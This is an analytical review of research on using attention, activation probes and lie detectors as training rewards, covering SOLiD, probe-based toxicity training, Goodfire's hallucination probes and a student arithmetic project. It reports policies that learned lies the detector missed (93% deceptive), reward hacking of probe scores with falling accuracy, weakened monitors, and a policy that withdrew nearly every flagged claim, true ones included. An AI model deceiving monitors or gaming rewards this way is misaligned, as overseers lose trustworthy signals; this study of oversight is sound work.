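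AttentionPO can work whether or not attention is interpretable, since its weights only have to improve training. Huang and colleagues say they don't assume that it is. They tried attention rollout, which combines attention across all layers and, according to earlier research, tracks token importance better than raw attention does. Yet it lowered the AlpacaEval score from 60.8 to 54.8, so the weights that help training most may not be the ones that best explain the model's output.

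The dispute matters more when attention is the reward. If a model can change its attention without changing how it reaches an answer, it can earn the reward without using the image any better. Molmo2-O's results are consistent with this. Its attention became clearly more concentrated, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

Training on attention weights also makes attention maps less useful for oversight. In an ordinary model, a map centered on a diagram is at least weak evidence that the model used the diagram. After training that rewards this pattern, the map would look much the same whether or not the diagram affected the answer. Liu and colleagues present attention maps from before and after training as evidence of better focus, but they had used attention to select the training data, so the maps aren't a held-out measure. A more independent test would be to change the relevant part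 of an image and check whether the answer changes.

### Reading what the heads pass on

An attention head's output also contains information that its weights leave out. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses these outputs to build a reward from at most 130 labelled examples. The model reads each example along with a question about whether the response meets some criterion, and a program records the average output of every head. A trial-and-error search then selects the heads most useful for judging correctly. To score a new response, the program gives the model the same question and replaces the outputs of those heads with the recorded averages. The reward is the probability that the model answers "Yes".

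This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 72.0% to 77.2% on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which the better response is known. Fine-tuning on 130 examples reached 73.6%, and the activation method reached 76.1% with 12 examples.

The paper also tests judges on pairs in which the wrong response has a feature that judges tend to favor, such as greater length. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the correct response over a longer wrong one in only 1.4% of cases. With 80 labelled examples, the activation method raised this to 78.4%. A second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, improved from 14.5% to 49.2%, which is still no better than guessing.

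The labelled examples supply the ground truth, and they involved the same kind of bias as the test. The results therefore show that the method can quickly learn to resist a known bias, but not that it resists unfamiliar ones. The main experiments also used fixed pairs of responses and did not train a policy on the reward. Training a policy this way would reinforce any bias that raises the probability of "Yes", including biases that the examples don't cover.

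## Preference pairs labelled with probes and lie detectors

Developers can also use a probe to label which response in a preference pair is better. This is most attractive for detecting lies, because a labeller may prefer a fluent false answer to a true one, while the model's activations may show that the fluent answer is false. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether such labels make a model honest or reinforce lies that the detector misses.

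### How the detector enters the labels

Cundy and Gleave call their method Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD). It assumes that expert labellers recognize lies and prefer the truth, but cost too much to check everything. Cheaper labellers tend to prefer a lie if nothing warns them about it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Experts mark a small set of responses as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a lie detector, which is a simple probe, on the original model's activations for these responses.
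3. The detector scores both responses in each of a much larger set of pairs. A response that scores above a threshold goes to an expert, and any other response goes to a cheaper labeller.
4. DPO or GRPO trains the policy on the resulting preference pairs. GRPO needs scores for new responses, so a reward model first learns to predict the preferences.

The researchers used commercial language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each example contains facts given to an assistant, a user's question and two responses, one of which contradicts the facts. In one example, an app has recommended age-inappropriate content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. One response reports the incident and the other denies it. The facts are in the prompt, so the ground truth is known for every pair. The researchers used 5%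 of the examples for the detector, another 5% as a test set, and the rest as preference pairs.

Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers. A lie that passes the detector scores 2, the truth scores 1 and a flagged lie scores −1. The probability that the lie wins the comparison is

exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(R_truth))

where R is the score. A lie that passes wins 73% of the time and a flagged lie about 12%. (The paper says 5%, but the formula gives 12%, which is also the figure in a follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*.)

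The detector's detection rate, the share of lies it flags, determines how often lies win comparisons. At a detection rate of 57%, lies win only 38% of all comparisons. A policy that learned only which kind of response usually wins would therefore become honest even with this mediocre detector. To gain from lying, the policy has to learn which lies the detector misses.

The detector matters most when lies are rare. Suppose 10% of 120,000 responses are lies, and a detector trained on 300 of them flags 80% of lies and 5% of truthful responses. SOLiD then needs about 18,000 expert reviews, and the average lie scores −0.4. If the experts instead reviewed the same number of randomly chosen responses, the average lie would score about 1.5, more than a truthful response. This comparison assumes the policy doesn't adapt to the detector.

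### When training produced honesty

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave deceptive responses to 22% of the prompts before training. The table shows three of the trained policies, each tested on 100 prompts. GPT-4o judged which responses were deceptive and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

| Training | Detection rate during labelling | Deceptive responses afterwards |
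|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the outcome changed abruptly. At detection rates below roughly 70%, the policies lied in more than 85% of their responses, and the detector used for labelling missed nearly all of these lies. At a detection rate of 57%, the policy lied in 93% of its responses even though truthful responses had won most of the comparisons, so the average preference can't explain the lying, and the policy had instead learned which lies the detector would miss.

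With DPO, deception rose only gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. The 15% in the table is not far below the original 22%, so DPO may have done more to preserve the model's honesty than to improve it.

Both algorithms used the same labels. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO samples eight new responses to each prompt and scores each one, so the policy can try different wordings and training reinforces the ones that score well. DPO trains on one pair per prompt, which other models wrote in advance. A developer who repeatedly sampled new pairs from the updated policy and labelled them with the same detector would probably lose some of this protection.

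A high detection rate helps partly because it leaves fewer examples of successful lies in the reward model's training data. If the detector flags 95% of lies, only one in 20 is such an example. To test this, the researchers trained a stronger reward model on the exact scores instead of the noisy preferences. GRPO then needed a more accurate detector to produce an honest policy. The deception rate was close to 25% when the detector caught 88% of lies and about 90% when it caught 70%. A developer who improves the reward model may therefore need to improve the detector as well.

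The KL penalty had a large effect when the detector was weak. At a detection rate of about 68%, deception fell toward zero as the penalty coefficient β increased. With β below 0.05, about 90% of responses were undetected lies, and at very low values they all followed nearly the same template. At a detection rate of 91%, β mattered much less, and with DPO it made no significant difference.

The calculation used earlier for majority votes shows why β can matter so much. An undetected lie scores one point more than the truth, so the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of such a lie by e^(1/β). Suppose the policy starts with 99 truthful responses for every undetected lie. With β = 0.5, undetected lies end up as 7% of these responses, with β = 0.2 as 60%, and with β = 0.1 as more than 99%. Real runs rescale the rewards and stop before they reach this optimum, so these values of β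 don't correspond exactly to those in the experiments.

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, training on existing responses instead of new samples, strong regularization toward an honest model, and a separate monitor that is not used in training. Their evidence comes from one dataset with simulated labellers, in which every pair contained exactly one lie, so the thresholds could be quite different in other settings.

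### Whose activations the detector reads

The detector reads the original model's activations, not the policy's. During labelling, the original model processes the prewritten responses and the detector scores its activations. To test a trained policy, Cundy and Gleave ran the policy's responses through the original model and applied the detector there. In this frozen-copy design, changes to the policy's own activations can affect the score only by changing the text it writes.

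The deceptive GRPO policies therefore exploited a weakness the detector already had, since some false statements never produced a high score in the original model. Many lies by the policy with the 93% deception rate still scored well above truthful responses, but just below the threshold used in training. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also raised more false alarms. A developer who kept the old threshold would have seen few flagged responses and could have taken this as a sign of honesty.

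### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Hollinsworth and colleagues repeated the GRPO experiment on Llama models from 1 to 405 billion parameters, using a variant of GRPO. They adjusted the penalty during training so that every policy moved about equally far from its reference model. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

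The decline occurred because larger models were already more honest before reinforcement learning, and the KL penalty kept them close to that starting point. The trend may therefore not hold in runs that let the policy move further. The reward models did not cause the decline, since larger ones were better at recognizing successful lies.

The exact rates are also uncertain. The study had only one run for each setting of the largest model. Its GPT-4o judge agreed with a person on 43 of 50 responses, so the judge's error rate could be about as high as the 14% the study measured. The study counted a lie as undetected unless the detector's confidence was at least 99.9%, and a less strict threshold would count fewer lies as undetected.

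Both studies also tested SOLiD-Defer, a variant in which no expert reviews the flagged responses. Each flagged response automatically scores −1, even if it is true, so the detector's output becomes a pseudo-label. In Cundy and Gleave's example of 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful responses, with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 1%, this saves 48,600 expert reviews. In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs, deception rose again at detection rates above 90%, where false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not see this rise. At detection rates of at least 90%, their policies had undetected deception rates of roughly 10% to 20% with or without the experts.

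False alarms became much more common when the detector was trained on different data. For Qwen models, a detector trained on another dataset flagged more than 30% of truthful responses at a detection rate of 90%. When the preference pairs contained an 8B Llama model's own responses, a detector trained on text by other models flagged more than half of the truthful responses at high detection rates.

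In SOLiD-Defer, every such false alarm causes training to discourage a truthful response. Even with a false alarm rate near 50%, the variant produced about as little undetected deception as the version with experts. But the study did not measure how training affected the model's broader capabilities, so the wrong labels may still have been harmful.

### Training pairs from a toxicity probe

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) comes closer to pure self-labelling, because the model also wrote the responses that its activations were used to rank. The model, Gemma-3-1B without alignment training, responded to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled 500 of its responses as toxic or not, and the probe was trained on these examples. The probe's input was the average activation over each response in one of the model's layers.

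For each of 10,000 prompts, the original model wrote five responses. The one with the lowest probe score became the preferred response, and the one with the highest became the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz then used DPO to train the model on 70% of these pairs. For comparison, they also ranked responses with the text classifier and with the average score of ten probes.

Before training, 23% of responses were toxic. The table shows the results on 100 new prompts and how well three kinds of probe worked on the trained model. Training probes supplied the labels, held-out probes played no part in training, and retrained probes learned from the trained model's activations. AUROC is the chance that a toxic response scores higher than a non-toxic one.

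| Source of labels | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

After the model was trained on the probes' labels, the probes still detected toxicity well. Training on the classifier's labels damaged the held-out probes more, even though that training never used activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that a model trained on probe-ranked pairs has to preserve the features that distinguish the responses in each pair. But the DPO formula doesn't reward preserving those features, so preserving them would have to be a side effect.

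Another possible explanation is that training on the text classifier's preferences produced responses that the classifier misjudged. Because the classifier also measured the toxicity rate and supplied the labels treated as correct when testing the probes, these errors would make the 11% look better than it was and the probes look worse.

The results are also noisy, since each condition had only one run. A difference of three or four toxic responses in 100 could easily be chance. The lowest AUROC in the table, 0.770 for the retrained probes, is suspicious because the older probes scored 0.866. With enough data, a retrained linear probe should do at least as well as an older one, because it could learn the same weights. The gap suggests that the retrained probes had too few toxic examples, since 500 responses at a toxicity rate of 11% would contain only about 55.

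### Putting the probe in the loss

Wehner and Fritz also tested supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 toxic comments. A developer might want a model to learn the information in unfiltered web text without becoming more toxic. They added the probe's score to the usual loss:

L = −log p(x) + λ × s(h)

Here x is a training text, h is the model's average activation at the probed layer, s is the probe's estimated probability of toxicity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe's weights stay fixed while the model changes.

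Toxicity did not fall. It rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it.

| Penalty | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

A larger penalty did not clearly help. In tests with λ from 1 to 1,000 and three ways of combining ten probes, toxicity ranged from 32% to 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty. One reason may be that the training text is fixed, so the model can reduce the penalty only by changing its activations while it processes the same toxic comment. Those changes may not affect what it writes later.

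The small drop in AUROC may understate the damage to a deployed monitor. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the probe's scores but largely kept their order, and AUROC depends only on the order. Suppose a monitor flags scores above 0.5, and training lowers the scores of toxic responses from 0.9 to 0.4 and those of harmless ones from 0.2 to 0.05. AUROC stays at 1, but the monitor no longer flags anything.

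### What retraining can restore

In that example, lowering the threshold to 0.2 would fully restore the monitor. If training has also changed how the activations represent toxicity, a developer can train a new probe, as long as the activations still separate toxic responses from harmless ones.

Wehner and Fritz's results only weakly support their conclusion that retraining probes recovers high accuracy. Retraining raised AUROC from 0.942 to 0.973 after fine-tuning with one probe. With ten probes it made no difference, and after DPO the retrained probes did slightly worse than the held-out ones. The probes had lost little accuracy in most of these runs, so there was little to recover.

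Retraining the probe also requires new ground-truth labels. A text classifier can easily label the trained model's responses for toxicity, but labelling lies may be the hardest part of retraining. If the labellers can't recognize the lies that training has reinforced, they will mark them as truthful, and the new probe will learn the same mistake. Experts could label these lies correctly, but they would have to find them first. If 1% of responses are lies, they would need to check about 30,000 responses to collect 300 lies.

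A new probe also does not undo what the policy has learned. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes on the activations of their finished 8B and 70B policies and found about the same rates of undetected deception as with the original detector, so the original detector had not become outdated.

A high AUROC also can't show that the model has stopped producing toxic content internally. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether DPO removed the toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the responses. If the developer then uses the new probe to label more training data, it comes under the same optimization pressure as the old one, which is a reason to keep some probes out of training.

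### Direct and indirect pressure

The fine-tuning loss and the preference pairs put different kinds of pressure on the model. A typical probe computes s = σ(w·h + b), where w and b are its fixed weights and σ is the logistic function. If θ stands for the model's parameters, the gradient of the fine-tuning penalty is

λ × s(1 − s) × w·(∂h/∂θ)

The last factor describes how the activations change with the parameters. Each training step uses it to push the activations directly toward a lower probe score, even if the model's output stays the same.

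In reinforcement learning, the basic update for a response y is instead

A(y) × ∇ log π(y)

where A(y) is the advantage and ∇ log π(y) is the change in parameters that makes the response more likely. The probe's score affects only the number A(y). The update contains no derivative of the score, so it has no information about how to change the activations to lower it.

A DPO update is proportional to

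∇ log π(y⁺) − ∇ log π(y⁻)

The score does not appear here because it was used only to decide which response is y⁺ and which is y⁻. In both cases the pressure on the probe is indirect, because training makes responses with good scores more likely and the activations change only as a result.

If the probe reads the policy's own activations, its score can change even when the text doesn't. The full gradient of the average reward r then has two parts:

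average of r × ∇ log π(y) + average of ∇r

The second part is direct pressure, which standard reinforcement learning leaves out. It is exactly zero when the score comes from a frozen copy of the model, because the score can then change only if the text changes.

### Selection without a gradient through the probe

Indirect pressure can still favor undetected misbehaviour. Suppose GRPO samples four responses to a question and the reward model reproduces the SOLiD scores exactly.

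| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | +0.58 |
| Flagged lie | −1 | −0.96 |
| Flagged lie | −1 | −0.96 |
| Undetected lie | 2 | +1.35 |

The undetected lie gets more than twice the advantage of the truth. No gradient passes through the detector, but training can reinforce undetected lies without any information about how the detector works. Once the model samples a lie that the detector misses, training makes similar responses more likely.

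Long training can make a detector's rare misses important. Suppose one response in 5,000 is initially an undetected lie and the rest are truthful. A run with 150,000 sampled responses, as in Cundy and Gleave, would produce about 30 such lies even if their frequency never rose. With β = 0.1 and the same one-point gap in reward, the best policy under the KL penalty would lie undetected in 82% of its responses.

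This calculation assumes that the reward model gives every undetected lie its full score. In SOLiD, the reward model has to learn from preference pairs which lies the detector misses, and when misses are rare, it has few examples to learn from. If the probe's score is itself the reward, the policy is rewarded for every miss without this learning step.

The formulas show that a DPO label or a reward from a frozen copy doesn't directly push the policy to hide anything in its activations, but not that the policy will become honest. The 93% deception rate shows that selection alone can produce a policy that mostly tells undetected lies. This isn't inevitable, since a better detector, a stronger KL penalty or DPO led to much less deception under the same incentive. The 93% rate also doesn't show that the policy's activations stopped revealing lies, because the detector read the original model's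 activations.

Other experiments show that activation monitors can fail too. In deliberately adversarial tests, researchers have trained models to escape monitors that read their activations.

Training can shift a policy's activations in a way that lowers the scores of a probe reading them, even when no gradient passes through the probe. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) observed this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, where they used a probe only to adjust the reward. Excluding flagged rollouts from the update, instead of penalizing them, prevented the shift. Some misbehaviour remained because rollouts that the probe missed were still rewarded.

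## Probes as rewards: the hallucination experiment and the failures

A developer can skip preference pairs and use a probe's score directly as the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Features as Rewards* (2026) to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. The trained model made fewer false claims, and they report that the probes still worked after training. But in a student project that rewarded a probe's score on arithmetic problems, the score rose almost to its maximum while accuracy fell.

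### An outside grader teaches the probes

The experiment used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Gemma answered about 20,000 questions four times each. The questions called for long factual answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, then listed the checkable claims in each answer and looked them up on the web. It checked every claim twice, and a claim counted as supported or unsupported only if both checks agreed. Of nearly 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported, and the rest were undecided. The average answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

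Next, Gemma received each unsupported claim again, with a note that a grader had flagged it, and could maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions, again using web search. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the mistake, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train four probes on the original model's activations:

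- The localization probe finds the stretches of text that make a claim.
- The classification probe estimates how likely a claim is to be false.
- The correction probe estimates how likely a correction is to fix the mistake without adding a new one.
- The retraction probe estimates how likely a retraction is to withdraw the specific mistake.

The ground truth therefore comes from Gemini's web searches. The activations contain information about whether a claim is true, but Gemini's labels determine what the probes learn to detect. This makes the method more like an inexpensive approximation of an outside fact-checker than a model grading itself.

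The researchers also had Gemma grade itself more directly, by writing ratings from 1 to 10 for its own corrections and retractions. A single response from the original model resolved 17% of the false claims the probes had flagged. Choosing among 256 responses using Gemma's written ratings raised this to 22%, and using the probes raised it to 34%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy trained on the written ratings hallucinated more than before. However, the probes had the advantage of training on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, which the written ratings lacked.

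### From a flagged claim to a reward

Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy answers a batch of questions.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the answers. The localization and classification probes use its activations to flag claims that are at least 70% likely to be false.
3. The policy sees a flagged claim in a separate context and writes 32 responses to it.
4. The frozen copy also judges the form of each response in words. Illegible responses get a reward of −0.2. Vague responses and those that maintain the claim get 0.
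5. For the remaining responses, the frozen copy's activations go to the correction or retraction probe, and the probe's estimate becomes the reward. Retractions earn at most about two thirds as much as corrections.
6. The update compares each response with the average of its group, much as GRPO does.

In one test answer, the policy wrote that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's rail signalling business in 2005. The decision came in 2019. When the probes flagged the claim, the policy replied that it wasn't aware of a blocked acquisition in 2005 and that the user should check the source. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction.

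Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, because the policy doesn't need to know the right answer. Early in training, the policy learned to retract almost every claim it resolved. After 60 steps, it resolved 52.9% of correctly flagged claims but corrected only 2.6% (all figures are averages over three runs). To prevent the policy from relying on retractions, the training procedure lowers their reward whenever they make up more than 40% of the responses. After 360 steps, the policy resolved a similar share, 52.2%, but its responses were more informative because it corrected 16.5% of the claims and retracted 35.7%.

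### What the 58% consists of

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 new questions. This is for the policy and the probes combined, with the probes also used to choose the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim. The table shows the reduction in terms of the average number of false claims per answer.

| Stage | False claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
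| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained policy on its own | 15.8 | 10 |
| With corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the claims they resolve | 7.4 | 13 |

The 35 points come from false claims that the policy never makes. When the probes flag a claim, the system inserts the policy's correction or retraction right after it, and the policy continues writing from there. Later sentences are less likely to build on the mistake, and the policy seems to become more cautious in general. The 13 points come from false claims that remain in the text with a correction or retraction next to them.

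Anyone who used the trained model without the probes would get only the 10 points. Those points are still interesting because training rewarded only the responses to flagged claims, not the original answers. They don't come from making fewer claims, since the average stayed at about 63 per answer.

Much of the 58% reduction also requires no training. The original model, run in the same system with a single response per flagged claim, already had 31% fewer hallucinations. Goodfire's companion post, *Features as Rewards*, attributes about 25 of those points to the inserted text alone. The trained policy, also with a single response per claim, reaches about 57% by the paper's formula. Training therefore added roughly 25 points, and choosing among 32 responses added about one more.

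Supervised fine-tuning on the probes' training data achieved less than reinforcement learning with the probes. In a single run, the fine-tuned model reached 39% with the probes and inserted text, and its own answers contained as many false claims as before.

### Missed claims and false alarms

With corrections in the text, about 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false (precision 0.85), and the probes found 56% of all false claims (recall 0.56). Without inserted text, precision was 0.88 and recall 0.61. A reader who treated every unflagged claim as verified would therefore accept many false ones.

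When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original model maintained it 38% of the time, but the trained policy did so only about 0.1% of the time. This happened because maintaining a claim always earned a reward of 0, while an acceptable correction or retraction always earned a positive reward, even when the claim was true. The classification probe's output therefore acted as a pseudo-label, and the policy learned to correct or retract nearly every claim the probe flagged.

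As a result, the policy wrongly changed or withdrew about 0.9 true claims per answer. The 13 points in the table are net of this damage. Reviewers lost little information, because the original model had also stood by about 40% of its false claims, so its willingness to defend a claim was weak evidence that the claim was true.

### Cost and side effects

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for 300 steps would have cost at least $344,000 in search fees. Computing the probe rewards cost about $3,800, or roughly 90 times less. (Goodfire's post puts all 360 steps at about $2,500.)

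The comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. If Gemini checked the claims in batches of ten, twice each, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions one at a time, the search fees at the same price would be about $58,000. Including these fees would reduce the advantage from 90 times to between five and six times for a single run. Reusing the probes in later runs would increase the advantage again.

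Nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by one point or less. On the tenth, a broad knowledge test called MMLU, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so that drop is probably not due to chance. The mathematics test could have missed a real decline. The original model scored 23.3% on it in this setup but 83.8% in Google's report, so the scoring probably marked many correct answers wrong.

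Inserted text sometimes made an answer break down. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the policy first corrected a detail and then wrongly wrote that it did not know the case. In the rest of the answer, it discussed the case and retracted what it had just written. About 3% of answers broke down in this way.

### Did the probes survive?

Goodfire argues that the policy's behaviour was much easier to change than its representations, so the probes remained useful. The evidence differs between the monitoring probes and the reward probes.

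The monitoring probes only selected which claims the policy had to reconsider. Training never rewarded the policy for lowering their scores, so the fact that they still work is little evidence of how a probe would fare under optimization. Their recall did fall slightly. Without inserted text, they detected 62.2% of the original model's false claims and 60.7% of the trained policy's, and recall was lower in all three trained runs than in any of the three tests of the original model. The number of false claims they detected fell by 12%, while the number they missed fell by only 6.5%, probably because the policy practised only on flagged claims and became more careful mainly about similar ones.

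Training put optimization pressure on the reward probes, because it reinforced whatever they scored highly. To test them, Prasad and colleagues had the trained policy write 32 responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one. The chosen responses resolved 55.5% of the false claims when the probes ran on the original model's activations, and 55.3% when they ran on the trained policy's. The probes evidently ranked the responses about equally well in both cases. The paper's text describes this as a single-seed test, but its full results list three seeds, and these figures are their averages.

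Similar results with both sets of activations don't show that the probe ranked the responses well, because a useless probe would also have given similar results. A single response from the trained policy already resolved 52.2% of the claims, so choosing among 32 responses added only three points with either set. On the original model, the same selection had raised the share from 17.1% to 30.7%.

The smaller gain doesn't prove that the probes deteriorated either. The 32 responses may have been more alike after training, which would have left less to choose from. The selection also starts with a majority vote between correcting and retracting, and this shifted the trained policy's choices toward corrections, the harder option. A more direct test would be to measure the reward probes' AUROC on freshly labelled responses from the trained policy.

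Another weakness of the evaluation is that Gemini both supplied the probes' labels and graded the final results. If Gemini tends to accept a certain kind of bad correction, the probes learn to reward it, the policy learns to write it, and Gemini counts it as a success. In one published example, the policy had invented a specific highway crash as a cause of severe blood loss. It replaced the crash with a general statement that blood loss can come from internal bleeding, and Gemini marked the claim as fixed. The grade may be fair, but the example shows how a policy could earn credit with safe generalities.

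Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 labels and grades by hand, which is some protection, but they don't report how many were wrong. Their test of overall quality also relied on Gemini, which picked the trained policy's answer in 508 of 999 pairs, about what chance would give.

The researchers write that the policy might learn to evade the probes with further optimization, and Goodfire calls the result "only a first data point". No outside group appears to have published a reproduction.

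### What a frozen copy does and doesn't prevent

Prasad and colleagues credit the frozen copy with keeping the policy from evading the probes. As in the lie-detector experiments, the same text always gets the same score, so the policy can increase its reward only by writing something different.

But freezing the copy also preserves the probe's mistakes, even if the probe is well calibrated on the original model's responses. Suppose a correction probe gives 1,000 responses a score of 0.9, and 900 of them are good. The probe is perfectly calibrated at that score, but the 100 bad responses get the same score as the good ones.

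| Type of correction | Responses | Good ones | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 960 | 890 | 93% |
| Vague | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The policy can write a specific correction of this quality only when it has learned the right fact, but it can write a vague one about almost anything. Training therefore makes vague corrections more common. If they eventually replace the specific ones, only 25% of the responses are good, although the average score is still 0.9 and neither the frozen copy nor the probe has changed.

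Two earlier cases followed this pattern. In one, a policy trained on self-certainty rewards computed by a frozen copy learned to pad its answers with solved problems. In the other, a frozen copy supplied the lie detector's activations, and by the end of the experiment 93% of responses were deceptive.

As extra protection, the judge in the hallucination experiment gave vague corrections no reward, and a stricter check limited the reward for corrections less precise than the original claim. Such checks work against weaknesses the developer has thought of, but they come from the same frozen model, so they make their own mistakes, which don't change during training.

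### A probe that selects well and trains badly

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) tested a probe reward on problems where a program could check every answer. It is a student project for a Stanford course and covers one small model and one type of problem, so it deserves less weight than a full study. But it measured the gap between reward and accuracy more directly than the hallucination experiment could.

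The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters. Each problem gives it three or four numbers to combine into an expression that equals a target. The students first trained the model with the program's verdicts as the reward. They then trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's next answer would be correct from the activations at the end of its reasoning.

The probe did this with an AUROC of 0.98. When the model answered each problem 16 times, choosing the response with the highest probe score raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the students accepted answers only for the half of the problems on which the probe was most confident, 98% of those answers were right. Results were similar for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, though selection raised its accuracy less.

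Then they made the probe's score the only reward and trained for about 100 steps. The table shows the run that started from the already trained model.

| Step | Average probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

For the first 20 steps, the reward rose and accuracy held steady, so a short test would have missed the problem. A second run started from an earlier version of the model, one not yet trained on the program's verdicts. Its accuracy started falling almost immediately and dropped from 30% to 17%, while the probe's score again reached 0.99.

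The students found a plausible cause. Correct answers in the probe's training data often came with orderly reasoning, including phrases such as "step by step" and "the answer is", so the probe had learned to associate this style with correctness. The students checked each response for seven such markers. The share of responses with at least three rose from 15% in the model that had supplied the probe's training data to 100% in the second run. Given the numbers 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, the policy wrote its usual orderly introduction and then gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84.

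The probe read a copy of the policy that the students replaced with the latest version in each round, which may have made the failure worse. With a fully frozen copy, the probe would probably still have rewarded the same style, because it had learned to favor that style before the reward runs began.

A probe can also stay accurate through training that doesn't use it as a reward. The students fitted another probe before the model trained on the program's verdicts. After that training, the older probe still had an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.982 for a newly fitted one.

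They also report that the probe's direction in activation space had more influence on the model's answers after training on the probe's score. Pushing the trained model's activations in that direction gave accuracy eight points higher than pushing them in a random direction. But the test covered only 97 partial responses, and before training, the probe's direction had given accuracy up to seven points lower than a random one, so the effect could easily be chance.

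### Why the two experiments may have differed

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Hallucination experiment | Student project |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 billion parameters | 0.5 billion parameters |
| Data for the reward probes | about 628,000 graded responses | responses to about 400 problems |
| Other checks in the reward | legibility, action and specificity | none |
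| Copy the probes read | frozen throughout | replaced each round |
| KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Training steps | 360 | about 100 |

Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so the main cause is unknown. The probes' training data may matter a great deal. The student probe's training data had few examples of orderly but wrong reasoning, while the correction probe's had more than 350,000 failed corrections. The students suggest training a probe on correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral style, but they did not test this.

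The hallucination run may also have involved less optimization than its 360 steps suggest, because its learning rate was lower. In the student project, the score and accuracy diverged only after about 30 steps, so the hallucination policy might not have reached that point yet. Extending the hallucination run until graded success stopped rising would show whether the probes resist optimization or had only been exposed to a limited amount of it.

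### High scores without better robot actions

A signal can also fail when a system uses it only to choose. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 robotics study, tested this on Octo-Base, a model that controls a simulated robot. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then built a reward from features associated with success.

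A program compared several candidate sequences of movements and chose the one with the highest feature score, without training the robot model on this reward. The chosen sequences scored much higher than random ones, but the robot completed the task in only one of four episodes. The original model had succeeded in all four. The robot also succeeded in one of four episodes when the program chose candidates at random, and in one of four when it used randomly selected features.

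Four episodes are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers' own sampling procedure, without the feature reward, succeeded three times. If that procedure and the feature-based choice were equally good, a gap of at least two successes would still occur about half the time by Fisher's exact test. The results therefore don't show that the feature reward made the robot worse, but a large increase in the reward brought no visible benefit, even though the features had looked informative beforehand.

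Selection worked in the student project, where the probe was trained on checked answers and judged complete attempts. The robot program had to judge short sequences of movements before their outcome was known. A feature common in successful episodes may reflect how far the task has progressed without indicating which movement should come next.

### Safer ways to use the same probe

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tried keeping the probe in training without using it to define success. In one version, they multiplied the probe's score by the program's correctness score, which was 1 for a correct answer and at most 0.1 for a wrong one, so a wrong answer could get at most 0.1 even with a perfect probe score. The model's first answer was correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% when training used the program's score alone.

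In another version, the model wrote eight responses to each problem, and the probe picked the four used for the update. The reward was still the program's verdict. First-answer accuracy was 59.8%, and the model gave about half as many answers per response, usually just one. Neither gain in accuracy was statistically significant when the students counted one response per problem. More importantly, accuracy didn't collapse in either run.

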